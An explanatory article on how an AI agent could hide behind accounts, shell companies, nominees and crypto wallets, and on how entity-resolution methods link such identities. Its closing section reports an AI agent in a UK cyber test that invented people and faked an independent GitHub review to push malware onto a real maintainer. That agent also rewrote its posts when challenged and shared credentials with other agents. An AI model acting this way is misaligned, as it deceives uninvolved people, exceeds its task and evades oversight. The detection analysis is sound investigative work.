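# How separate accounts, shell companies, hired people and crypto wallets could hide that one AI is behind many actions

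## What it means for separate identities to hide one author

People and organisations often act under more than one name. A business group trades through subsidiaries, and a novelist may publish under a pen name. Most of this is lawful and harmless. The same arrangements can also keep a bank, an online platform or a government agency from noticing that one party is behind many actions, and criminals have long used them this way. AI agents raise a new form of this problem. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a browser or a payment service, observes the outcome and plans again. In principle, such an agent could hold accounts, form companies, hire people and spend cryptocurrency to pursue an aim its operators do not know about.

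Suppose an AI rents computing power under a personal name, buys laboratory supplies through a small company, and pays a contractor from a cryptocurrency wallet to do some bench work. The cloud provider sees a paying customer, the supplier sees a modest order for ordinary goods, and the contractor sees a short job for a client who prefers to pay in crypto. None of them has any reason for alarm. Only someone who compared the three records would see a single project that nobody has reviewed and that might be dangerous.

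Call whoever decides on a set of actions their author, whether that is a person, an organisation or an AI system, and whatever names the actions go under. Call any name under which someone can act an identity: an account, a company, a wallet, a borrowed personal name. An investigator looking at the example could then ask three different things:

1. Who is this identity?
2. Do these two identities share an author?
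3. Is that author an AI?

Answering one of these questions often does not help answer the others. A bank may know exactly who a company's director is but not know that the director takes orders from a cloud provider's client. A website may be sure that one party runs two accounts without knowing who that party is. Evidence that an AI operates two identities does not show that they share an author, because many unconnected people use the same few models.

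### Unlinkability and the Sybil attack

The AI in the example needs its identities to be what privacy researchers call unlinkable. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, call two or more items, such as messages, actions or people, unlinkable when an observer cannot sufficiently distinguish whether they are related. Unlinkability always depends on who the observer is and what records they have, so two accounts can be unlinkable for a shop but plainly linked for the bank that serves both. Pfitzmann and Hansen call the observer an "attacker" without implying blame, so the term also covers a fraud investigator.

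They also define the difference that looking makes. Suppose that any of 10,000 customers could equally well have made either of two purchases. Before examining anything, an observer should put the chance of a common buyer at 1 in 10,000. If it is still 1 in 10,000 after the observer has studied every available record, the observer has learned nothing. If it has risen to 1 in 10, the observer has learned a great deal, even though a bet on the link would still lose nine times out of ten. Two actions are unlinkable, in the sense that matters here, when the observer cannot tell, better than before looking, whether they share an author. (An observer who knew of the link from the start learns nothing new either, but in that case there was nothing left to hide.)

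Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that the observer forgets nothing, so unlinkability can only stay the same or decrease. Each new payment or login is another chance to link the identities, and an old log may become useful years later if the observer obtains a second log to compare it with. They allow one exception, which is that deliberately false information can make the observer less sure which records to believe. This exception deserves more weight with AI than they gave it, because a language model can produce plausible false records at very little cost.

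In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent parties in any system that counts or trusts them separately, such as a vote or a page of product reviews. Douceur named the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He had in mind networks that keep copies of a file on several strangers' machines, so that one dishonest stranger cannot destroy it. This protection fails if a single stranger owns all the machines. The AI in the invented example gains only by keeping its three identities apart, since nobody is counting them. Like a Sybil attacker, though, it depends on observers being unable to tell that the identities share an author.

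Douceur proved that it is very hard to prevent one party from posing as many from inside a network. If no authority vouches for identities, the network can test newcomers by giving each a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve. But a party with fifty times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as fifty participants, even if the network tests everyone at the same moment. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the party can create any number of identities, because it can reuse the same machine to solve each puzzle under a new name. Recommendations from existing members don't solve the problem, because a party that controls enough members can have them vouch for any number of invented ones.

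Disk space is a partial exception. The network can keep demanding fresh excerpts of data that each member has promised to store, and a party that uses the same disk space for several identities will eventually fail, but the test takes up most of the disk. Douceur concluded that without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the authority must ensure that each party holds exactly one identity, that Douceur offered no method for this, and that in practice it takes a costly manual or in-person process.

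### Companies, nominees and customer checks

Outside computer networks, states act as central authorities by issuing passports and registering companies. But company law was never meant to limit each party to one identity, and a genuine passport can serve someone other than its holder.

A shell company is a legally registered company with little or no business of its own. It is useful to a hidden author because it can sign contracts, own property and open a bank account in its own name, and because one person may lawfully form many of them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, studied 106 cases of hidden ownership in *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018). Shell companies were the main device in these schemes. Front companies, which show a real or pretended business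 to make another activity look legitimate, turned up less often.

A nominee is a person or company that appears as owner or director on another's behalf. CFATF's *Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a note from the Caribbean counterpart of FATF, calls the other party the nominator, who instructs the nominee directly or indirectly. Some nominees are professionals who sell the service, which is legal in most countries. Others are informal, such as a spouse, child or business associate. FATF–Egmont Group found nominees in a large majority of its cases. Nominees are one kind of facilitator, a wider class of people who are paid to provide a hidden author with an identity, an address, equipment or labour.

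A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if someone else is named on paper. If a woman owns a company that owns a shoe business, she is the beneficial owner of the shoe business. This definition assumes that the chain of ownership ends with a human. *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), by the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, describes a case in which it might not. Someone asks an open-source AI to make money, the AI decides to set up companies, and the person who asked owns no part of them. The group proposes that anyone who receives benefits from a company, such as dividends, should count as an owner. Colombia already includes benefits in its definition. This works if someone receives the profits, but it may not if the AI keeps the money in the company and spends it on its own aim.

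Banks and other regulated firms use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what to expect of them. For a company, staff examine the registration, the identity documents of the people behind it and the stated line of business, and later compare the account's activity with what they were told. These checks concern a single customer, so staff can complete every step without asking whether the same author is behind another one. If the other identity is a customer of a different firm, staff could seldom find out even if they asked.

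In the invented example, a bank could check the laboratory company thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The director is a real person with a genuine passport, but is a nominee, and the passport doesn't show whose instructions the director follows. As in Douceur's network that tests newcomers one at a time, the author can get one identity past one bank and then present the next identity to the next bank. But a computer can be reused freely, whereas each new name at a bank requires another willing person or another convincing forgery. How much that requirement would hinder an AI is one of the main points in dispute.

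KYC checks are also a poor way to find out whether the author is an AI. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that KYC and biometric checks rely on a body or a legal person, and an AI agent has neither. An agent that tried to pass a face check itself would have to fake the face, but if it hired a nominee, that person would pass with a real one.

### Cheap identities against common traces

Some researchers expect that an AI could keep its identities separate fairly well, mainly because it could create them so easily. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an agent's capabilities can be duplicated at almost no cost, and that schemes for limiting each human to one account, which rely on biometrics or social ties, do not carry over to agents. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that people who want to rig a vote with false participants must recruit helpers, which is slow, while an operator of agents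 needs only enough computing power. Hundreds of copies could present the same credential and each would pass, because a valid credential shows which model is running and that a trusted operator issued it, but not how many copies are using it.

An AI agent might also be able to obtain companies. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network imagines an agent that is asked to design an appealing shoe and decides to test its appeal by selling it. Where registration is fully online, the agent could pose as a human to form a company or buy a dormant one, and could open accounts in the same way. Knobel adds that such an agent might form hundreds of companies and that the threat of prison would not deter it. The article is openly speculative and reports no actual case. However, *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security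 Institute (AISI), describes an agent that did invent several people during a test in July 2026.

An AI might also make fewer slips than a person. Someone running twenty false names gets tired, confuses one story with another or falls out with a partner. An AI could keep a complete file on each name and consult it before every message. This is plausible, but it is the least tested part of the case.

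*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals (the people for whom the agents act) behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is an average of nearly 90 agents per person if the count of humans is complete, which it may not be. The figures show that agent identities are easy to multiply, but not that they are hard to link, since the researchers did trace a very large number of agents to a small number of people. Running many agents is also not in itself a deception.

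Others expect the separation to fail, because three identities that have no contact with one another cannot carry out one project. In the invented example, the company needs money before it can buy supplies, the supplies have to reach the contractor, and the contractor needs instructions that depend on the results of the computing. So money moves, machines log in, events follow one another at intervals that suggest a link, and the purchases make more sense together than separately. Creating more identities does not remove these connections and probably adds to them. Reid and colleagues' controls against Sybil attacks by agents therefore include statistically detecting clusters of accounts from their metadata and behaviour, much as online marketplaces do with fake reviews.

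The FATF–Egmont cases give this view some support. In most of them, the owner combined indirect control, through layers of companies and helpers, with some direct control. The owner relied on indirect control alone in only a limited number of cases, likely because an owner who gives up all direct control may lose the assets to a nominee. An AI that depended on a nominee would run the same risk. But the authorities had found all of these cases, and owners who left no direct connection would be the least likely to appear among them.

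People hired by an AI could expose it, though the 106 cases suggest they would seldom do so unprompted. Most of those cases involved professional intermediaries, each of whom was a potential witness. FATF–Egmont Group judged about half of them complicit, and only four of the intermediaries recognised and reported suspicious activity. If Knobel is right that an agent could form companies and open accounts entirely online, an AI might need fewer people than a human offender does.

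The two views, then, disagree less about whether traces exist than about whether anyone can compare them. In the invented example, the cloud provider has login records and a payment card, the supplier has a company number and a delivery address, and the contractor has a wallet address. The card and the wallet may well draw on the same funds, but none of the three can tell that from its own records. For companies alone, Tax Justice Network's *No, the proposals are not enough* (2022) called for a central platform where an authority could find every legal vehicle connected to one beneficial owner. Such a platform would still leave out the cloud account and the wallet, and if the nominee had lied about the owner, it would list the laboratory company under the wrong name.

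## How records are matched to one owner

Suppose an investigator can see the records of all three firms in the invented example, perhaps under a court order. The records still carry different names, so the investigator must work out which of them belong together. The standard method is entity resolution, which uses statistics to match records that refer to the same person or company, within one database or across several. LIMSWiki's *Record linkage* traces the idea to a 1946 article in a public health journal. Entity resolution is usually used to bring together scattered records of one person, such as a census form and a hospital file.

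Matching two companies to the same owner is harder because each record describes a different company. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, gives the example of HEICO, which owns Blue Aerospace. A corporate filing records the ownership, but nobody could infer it from the two names.

In either case, the software cleans the records, picks out pairs worth comparing, compares each pair field by field, scores the comparison and groups the matched pairs.

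### Cleaning and blocking

Cleaning puts the records into a common form. The software ignores capitalization, punctuation and stray spaces, along with words like "Inc" and "Holdings" that thousands of unrelated companies use.

A million companies make about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare in detail. The next step, called blocking, therefore selects only plausible pairs for comparison, such as companies that share a postcode or an unusual word. If blocking leaves out a true pair, no later step can recover it.

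Gupta measured how many true links blocking loses, using 114,230 recipients of US federal contracts, which make 6.5 billion pairs. Comparing only companies whose names shared a distinctive word cut this to 1.5 million pairs but kept just 69% of the true links between companies and their parents. Most of the lost links joined companies whose names shared no distinctive word, often because one had bought the other. Gupta also tried matching by spelling fragments, sound, location and closeness of meaning, but all seven schemes together proposed only 6.8% of these links. When Gupta skipped blocking and gave such pairs directly to matching programs, the best program recognised 4.7% of them.

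These companies were not hiding their owners, because the links counted as true in the data are those that suppliers themselves reported to a government registry. The registry data are also messy. Two federal sources named substantively different parents for 18.5% of the 248 companies that Gupta could check in both. But most of the links between dissimilar names are real. Subsidiary lists filed with the US securities regulator confirmed 64% of those Gupta checked, compared with 0.16% when Gupta used the lists of other parents chosen at random.

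An AI could easily give its companies dissimilar names, so names would probably be little help to an investigator. Blocking would have to use something harder to vary, such as an address or a bank account. Blocking on location captured only 2.4% of the difficult links in Gupta's data, but this was partly because most of the parent companies had not received a contract themselves and so had no address on file.

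### Scoring a pair

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) set out the model that most statistical matching still follows. The model uses two probabilities for each field. For ownership, m is the chance that the field agrees when two records share an owner, and u is the chance that it agrees when they do not. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the matching program Splink from Britain's Ministry of Justice, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. In matching records of the same person, a date of birth might have an m of 0.98, because clerks make occasional mistakes, and a u of about 0.0001, because few strangers share one.

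Agreement on the field multiplies the odds of a true link by m/u, and disagreement by (1−m)/(1−u). The calculation starts from the prior odds, which reflect the base rate of true links among all the pairs.

In an invented example, two companies come from a register in which about one pair in a million shares an owner, so the prior odds of a shared owner are 1 in 1,000,000. The two companies have the same address and telephone number but different directors.

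| Field | Result | m | u | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | agrees | 0.6 | 0.001 | 600 |
| Telephone | agrees | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 50,000 |
| Director | differs | 0.7 | 0.0001 | about 0.3 |

Multiplying the prior odds by the three factors gives final odds of about 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that the companies share an owner. Nearly all of the evidence for a shared owner comes from the matching telephone number. If the telephone numbers also differed, that factor would drop from 50,000 to about 0.5, and the final odds would be about 1 in 11,000. If the addresses differed as well, the odds would be about 1 in 17 million, which is lower than the prior odds. An author who gives the two companies different details in all three fields can therefore prevent this evidence from linking them.

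Fellegi and Sunter allowed for three decisions: match, non-match, and not enough evidence to say. The user sets an upper and a lower threshold, and people review the pairs in between. As *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) explains, Fellegi and Sunter proved that their rule leaves the fewest undecided pairs for any chosen rates of false and missed matches. They stated the rule in terms of those error rates, and the prior odds used above come from a later Bayesian reading of the same model. A pair at 9 to 1 odds would naturally go to review, since a clerk could check it cheaply and a bank should not close accounts on evidence that is wrong one time in ten.

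The software usually estimates m and u from the data. It starts with a guess about which pairs match, calculates m and u from that guess, scores the pairs again, and repeats these steps until the values stop changing much.

Matching software is weaker when the owner is hiding, because the pairs it learns from mostly belong to people who were not trying to deceive anyone, and whose details differ because of typing errors or an office move. Jeff Jonas of Senzing, which sells matching software, says in *Channel Separation* that clever offenders vary their names, addresses, birth dates and emails on purpose. Hiring nominees has the same effect. Suppose the software had learned from ordinary business groups that companies with a common owner have the same director 98% of the time. A different director, even a hired nominee, would then count more heavily against common ownership, multiplying the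 odds by 0.02 instead of 0.3. The odds for the pair would be 0.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false links if true ones are rare enough. In the invented register, 500 billion pairs contain about 500,000 true links. A test that finds 90% of them and wrongly links one unrelated pair in 100,000 would report 450,000 true links and about 5 million false ones. Its recall, the share of true links it finds, would be 90%. Its precision, the share of reported links that are true, would be about 8%.

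Testing on a small sample hides this problem. In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2022) point out that opportunities for false links grow with the square of the number of records. In a toy experiment, they tested an algorithm whose precision on the full data was 52%. The standard test, which uses small sets of correctly sorted records, usually put its precision close to 100% and never below 80%.

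They found the same gap in PatentsView, a public database that groups US patents by inventor. It had scored nearly perfectly in earlier tests. Binette and colleagues corrected for how the test records had been chosen and estimated its precision at 79% to 91%, depending on the test set, and its recall at 91% to 96%. Some of these figures may be slightly too high, because the staff who checked a sample of inventors started from the database's groupings. Still, PatentsView performs well on millions of records, and inventors rarely have a reason to disguise their names.

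Language models do well at judging whether two records match. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested several matchers on samples of up to about 10,000 pairs, drawn from 755,540 labelled pairs from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. The rule-based program that OpenSanctions, which merges such lists, had used in production had 84.5% precision and 99.4% recall. GPT-4o had 98.8% precision and 99.1% recall, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 99.1% precision but only 92.1% recall.

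OpenSanctions' program and the language models made different kinds of errors. OpenSanctions had set its program to catch every possible match and leave the false ones to analysts. The program gave a score of 0.98, close to the maximum, to two different men on a Pakistani list who had the same name but different identity numbers and fathers' names. Language models more often rejected true matches, because the names were in different alphabets or a date or number contained a small error.

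These scores are much weaker evidence of how well a model could find a hidden owner. True matches made up 76.9% of the pairs, so a program that always answered yes would have had a precision of 77% and perfect recall. A third of all pairs were matches that followed automatically from other matches. The published results imply that GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 4% of the non-matching pairs. At that rate, if only one pair in a thousand were a true link, its precision would be about 2.5%. This somewhat understates the model's precision, because the non-matching pairs in the test had already passed through blocking and were unusually similar. Smith and colleagues also excluded deliberate evasion from the test. Newer models may score a little higher, but there is hardly any room left to improve on this test, and Smith and colleagues expect further gains to come from blocking, grouping and better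 use of human review.

### Shared addresses and missing identifiers

The Fellegi–Sunter calculation multiplies the factors as if the fields were independent, but often they are not. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives the example of city and postcode, where the postcode almost completely determines the city. If two records agree on both fields, the software counts much the same evidence twice.

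In the invented example, the two companies might have hired the same formation agent, a firm that sets up companies for clients and often lends them its address. The telephone number may come with the address. Suppose half the unrelated companies at that address also list the agent's telephone. Once the addresses agree, a matching telephone is as likely for unrelated companies as for related ones, so its factor is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1. The final odds, which were 9 to 1, fall to about 1 in 5,600.

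A shared address may also deserve less weight as evidence of a common owner. Britain's Insolvency Service investigated three connected firms that had provided registration and secretarial services to more than 11,000 companies, mostly for clients in China, and a court wound up all three in January 2026. According to the Insolvency Service's *UK business factory linked to registration of thousands of companies*, more than 8,500 companies were registered at one address in South Croydon in April 2024. Those companies form about 36 million pairs that share an address, and in nearly all of them the two companies could be unrelated.

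Giving each address its own value of u partly solves this problem. Winkler's *Frequency-Based Matching in the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, a US Census Bureau paper, describes how agreement on a rare value separates true from false matches better than agreement on a common one. In a register of a million companies, an address used by ten of them would have a u of 0.00001 and a factor of 60,000, while an address used by 8,500 would have a u of 0.0085 and a factor of only about 70. With this correction and the one for the telephone, the odds in the example fall to about 1 in 47,000.

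A hidden author could therefore go unnoticed simply by using a busy agent's address that many other clients share. The agent might know who the client is, but the three firms the Insolvency Service investigated had not done background checks on their clients.

A record that few people could have produced, such as a signed lease, can identify an owner when a widely shared address cannot. In a related British case, two firms that registered companies for overseas clients appeared to be controlled by the same man, who was not named on the company register. Sovereign Group's *UK Insolvency Service continues crackdown on firms exploiting Companies House register* reports that the firms had used one London flat as the registered office of 2,873 companies. An address shared by so many clients is weak evidence that any two of them are connected. The man denied all knowledge of the two firms, but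 Credit Connect's *Insolvency Service shuts two more businesses exploiting UK business register* says that records showed he held the lease on their address and had signed a rental agreement with one of them.

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if all databases identified each company by the same number. Birch (2026), in *The Know-Your-Business Business*, notes that national registration numbers are unique only within one country. The closest thing to a worldwide number is the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Governments introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators could not readily tell which firms were exposed to which. There are just over 3 million LEIs, while the commercial database Orbis covers more than 625 million businesses, so about one business in 200 has an LEI. Birch explains that companies mostly get one because regulations require it. A small laboratory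 company would probably never need one.

An LEI record also includes a company's parent, but this seldom helps find a hidden owner. The *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) from GLEIF, the foundation that runs the system, covers the quarter to the end of June 2026. Only 4% of registered entities reported a direct parent with an LEI, another 4% reported one without, and 89% reported no direct parent. Most of those 89% may well be correct, because "parent" here means a company that includes the entity in its consolidated accounts. Two companies owned by the same person can therefore both truthfully report no parent. The data also go stale when companies don't renew them every year as required, and only 62% of all LEIs were in good standing.

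### Evidence from the network

Comparing two records at a time misses links that run through a third. Two companies' records may have nothing in common, yet each company may have a director who also sits on the board of the same third company. Sancheti, Karlapalem and Vemuri (2026), in *Who Sits Where?*, searched for these links among more than 50,000 directors and 85,000 companies in India, with some 300,000 appointments between them. Their program starts at one company, moves to its directors, then to the other companies those directors serve, and so on. It can find clusters in which the same people and companies recur, which would take far too long to do by hand, especially in large family conglomerates.

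Shared contact details can link companies in the same way. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), a study of data brokers registered in California, lists six brokers, two of them with "Equifax" in their names, that gave the same telephone number, mailing address and email address. They did not list one another in the registry or as affiliates in their privacy policies. These brokers were easy to link, but a group trying to hide its connections would be unlikely to reuse all three details.

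Banks and platforms can add very strong evidence that no public register contains, such as which device logs in to an account and who pays its bills. The invented pair of companies whose telephones differed had odds of 1 in 11,000 of sharing an owner. If companies with a common owner share a device half the time and unrelated companies do so once in a million, finding that someone managed both companies' accounts from the same device multiplies those odds by 500,000, to 45 to 1. People who trace cryptocurrency group wallets by similar reasoning, and writing style can serve as another field to compare. One shared machine could therefore undo an AI's careful work on names, addresses and directors, although the AI could rent a separate machine for each company.

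Fraud investigators already look for links of this kind. In O'Reilly's *Fang Yu on machine learning and the evolving nature of fraud*, Yu, who founded a fraud-detection company, describes offenders who run large numbers of accounts and commit only small frauds with each. The company's software examines the connections among all users at once, and Yu says it can identify such accounts while they are still dormant. This is a vendor's claim, but the reasoning is sound, because accounts that each look ordinary may still have far more in common than the accounts of unrelated people would.

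Once the software has scored the pairs, it has to sort the records into groups. The simplest method is chaining, which puts A, B and C in one group if A matches B and B matches C, even if A and C have nothing in common. Chaining can expose an author who made only one revealing mistake, but one false link can merge two large, unrelated groups. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) reports that chaining is safe when the matcher's precision is above 90%, and that below 50% it produces enormous clusters of unrelated records. The invented test with a precision of 8% would therefore be useless for chaining.

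Several methods make grouping safer. *Entity Resolution in Practice* attaches each record only to its best-scoring neighbour, then compares the resulting clusters directly before merging any. *TransClean* (2025) uses the matches that a chain implies to find false links. If the matcher links A to B and B to C but rejects a match between A and C, one of the links may well be false. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) judges each link by the links around it, so a middling score can count inside a tightly connected group. This recovers true matches that chaining would drop, but it can give too much weight to a dense group of weak links, which the clients of one formation agent might form.

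If records A and B refer to the same person, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. Links through shared directors can't be chained this way, because a professional director may serve hundreds of clients who have never heard of one another. An investigator has to treat a shared director as one more piece of evidence about ownership, with its own m and u.

Network methods fail if the owner has no other connections in the data. Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, tested this on the Offshore Leaks database, journalists' compilation of several large leaks about offshore companies. Bingham removed 84,172 recorded links between companies and their beneficial owners and tried to recover them from the rest of the network. In each trial, a program had to choose between the true owner and a decoy with the same number of other links. For the 20.6% of owners with no other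 link, it did exactly as well as a coin toss, and Bingham proved that no method relying only on the shape of the network could do better. With one other link, it was right about 56% of the time, and with more than 40, about 95%. But in 94% of cases, the owner had three other links or fewer.

Extra links helped only if they led towards the company. In the Pandora Papers, one of the leaks, many owners had other links, but these led to addresses and agents that served different companies, and recovery stayed at or near chance. Names did not help much either, because 94.6% of the unconnected owners had a name that appeared nowhere else in the database.

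An AI could try to make each identity look like one of these unconnected owners, with a new name, address and agent every time. But Bingham's data came mostly from company paperwork and did not include the payments and logins that a working project leaves behind. Bingham recommends that investigators focus on the agents and addresses that conceal owners, because these are highly connected. The busiest 1% of intermediaries accounted for 62.7% of all links between companies and the firms that set them up, and a single address could connect about 37,000 people and companies. An AI that bought its companies from one of these large intermediaries would be hard to distinguish from the other clients, but its orders and payments would all be in one firm's files.

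## The false identities an AI agent made in a UK test, July 2026

The hidden owners in Bingham's data were human, but in at least one well-documented case an AI agent has invented people. It did so between 25 and 28 July 2026, while AISI was testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agent had no hidden aim. It invented the people to get a stranger's approval, which it had come to treat as a step towards finishing the task its testers had set.

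### What the agents did

AISI runs such tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must reach a protected piece of data. The July exercise consisted of 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Mythos 5, an invitation-only model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 had 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it overstepped in nine of them, or about one in five. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent.

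That agent worked for 34.5 hours. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's account published by the security firm Socket, says the agent searched the public internet for terms from the fictional range. Coincidental matches led it to two software developers who had nothing to do with the test. One of them maintained an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and anyone may propose changes. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would download the project's next version, and that malicious code in that version would let the agent in. To add the code, it needed the maintainer to accept its proposed change.

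The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented name and submitted a bug fix that looked ordinary but contained hidden malicious code. It also sent the developers files and messages from other invented senders, some carrying malicious code and some urging the maintainer to accept the fix. When another GitHub user warned publicly that the fix contained malware, the agent used a second account to pose as an unconnected user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced parts of AISI's technical report on a blog, includes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the endorsement "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated."

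This was a very small Sybil attack, in which one agent supplied both the contributor and the reviewer. Maintainers are often short of time and judge a change partly by who else vouches for it. The user who had raised the alarm was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters coverage, reports that Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts had answered him. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment.

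When challenged, the agent edited its earlier posts, rewrote the history of its code and said the malware was left over from private testing. AISI also found that the agent considered continuing under a new identity, but does not report that it did so.

In another run, a Mythos 5 agent left a credential for its GitHub account in a public place. AISI had isolated the runs from one another, but agents in other runs found the credential and took over the account. The agents left each other instructions on a shared project page. Published reports differ on what the first agent intended. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a deliberate leak to help other agents, while Gooding writes that the agent published the credential so that its own malware could use the account. The sharing was at least partly intended, because AISI found that an agent had offered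 to collaborate with others on the same challenge and had explained how to reuse what it left behind.

Several agents shared one account, which complicates the matching methods described above because those methods look for one author behind several identities. Each agent decided on its own actions, although all of them ran on the same model and had the same goal. An investigator who took the account to be one party would have merged the work of agents whose only contact was through GitHub.

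### What exposed the agent

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic from the websites it reaches. Tor use can often still be detected on the network the traffic leaves, and it is unusual in a government research institute. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious submission, and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

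The alert showed staff where to look, but they used the transcripts, which record the commands an agent ran and much of its reasoning, to connect the invented people. The institute searched the transcripts of the 122 runs, which Gooding says total 212,840 messages, with automated scanning and expert reading. One transcript showed the same agent creating two accounts, so nobody needed to estimate the odds that the accounts shared an author.

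Human offenders rarely keep such a complete record, and they don't usually leave it with someone else. An AI that runs on its developer's or customer's systems may have to do both. But the log helps only if somebody reads it, and the activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and several similar incidents was a lack of monitoring.

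Reading the log may not be enough either. The institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), discusses a separate incident at Anthropic in which Mythos 5 also attacked real systems. The company's after-the-fact monitor would likely have missed it, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. An agent that had moved to computers it rented might leave no transcript its developer could read.

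The attack on the software project failed because people examined the code, and the maintainer rejected the change after concluding that it contained malware. It did not matter who had submitted the change or whether the reviewer was independent. Inspecting what someone submits works equally well against one identity or fifty, but it would not have helped in the invented laboratory example, where each purchase looks harmless on its own.

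### What an outsider could have linked

Someone who could see only the public GitHub pages would have seen two accounts in one discussion, the second defending the first a few minutes after it posted. GitHub shows when an account joined, and both were less than a day and a half old because the agent had created them during a 34.5-hour run.

The odds of a link start much higher here than in a company register, because a discussion has only a handful of participants. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that in disputes like this one, 1 in 50 pairs of accounts that support each other has a single author, so the odds start at 1 to 49. Suppose also that both accounts are under two days old in half of the pairs with a single author, but in only 1 in 500 of the others. Finding that both accounts are that new then multiplies the odds by 250, to about 5 to 1. Comments a few minutes apart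 are common among strangers too, since GitHub notifies people of new replies, so the timing might only double the odds, to about 10 to 1. At those odds, a maintainer could sensibly ignore the endorsement, but GitHub should probably not close the accounts without looking further.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the age of the accounts. If the second account had been two years old, the same calculation would have left the odds at about 1 to 49, where they began. The July agent did not have two years to let an account age, but an agent working over a longer period might. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests of a later OpenAI model, the agent sometimes submitted harmless contributions before the malicious one, which gives an account at least a short history of good conduct.

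The messages that the agent sent outside GitHub also linked its false identities, and no technical skill was needed to notice, because all the invented people wanted the same obscure change to the same small project. A recipient could have seen this by comparing the messages with the GitHub discussion, although Gooding notes that the institute could not establish whether the recipients ever opened the files. An AI would avoid this mistake if it gave its identities requests that looked unrelated, as in the laboratory example.

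GitHub could see more than the public could, including sign-up details and login records. In a different run, it suspended an account that Mythos 5 had used to create malicious projects, and the agent appealed while posing as a human. So GitHub could identify an account by its behaviour without knowing which other accounts were linked to it. AISI later notified GitHub of the agents' activity and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, which suggests that GitHub had not found all of it alone.

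### Whether the model knew the people were real

AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. To find out the most the models could do, it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits. Some tasks were also misconfigured. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, according to Gooding, the instructions mistakenly excluded the target through which the agent was supposed to enter the network. This gave the agent some reason to think that the task had no legitimate solution. But in other runs, agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

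Outside researchers disagreed about how to interpret this. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, adding that talk of AI going rogue can obscure the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried, because agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen methods their operators had not authorised. Mitchell's point makes the case weaker evidence that an AI would set out to deceive people for its own ends. It has less bearing on whether an AI can invent people and use them together, and this agent plainly could.

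It also matters whether the agent knew the people were real, since inventing characters in a game is different from lying to strangers. iTnews reports that the agent at one point judged GitHub to be probably genuine, but the agent still appears to have concluded that the two developers were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with no internet access. They began with the agent's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. Then they let Mythos 5 continue, while another AI system made up the replies to its commands. In separate trials, they stopped and asked the model directly about the situation.

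After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked in all 25 trials that included the full 16 clarifications. Attacks fell to 3 of 25 trials only after the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

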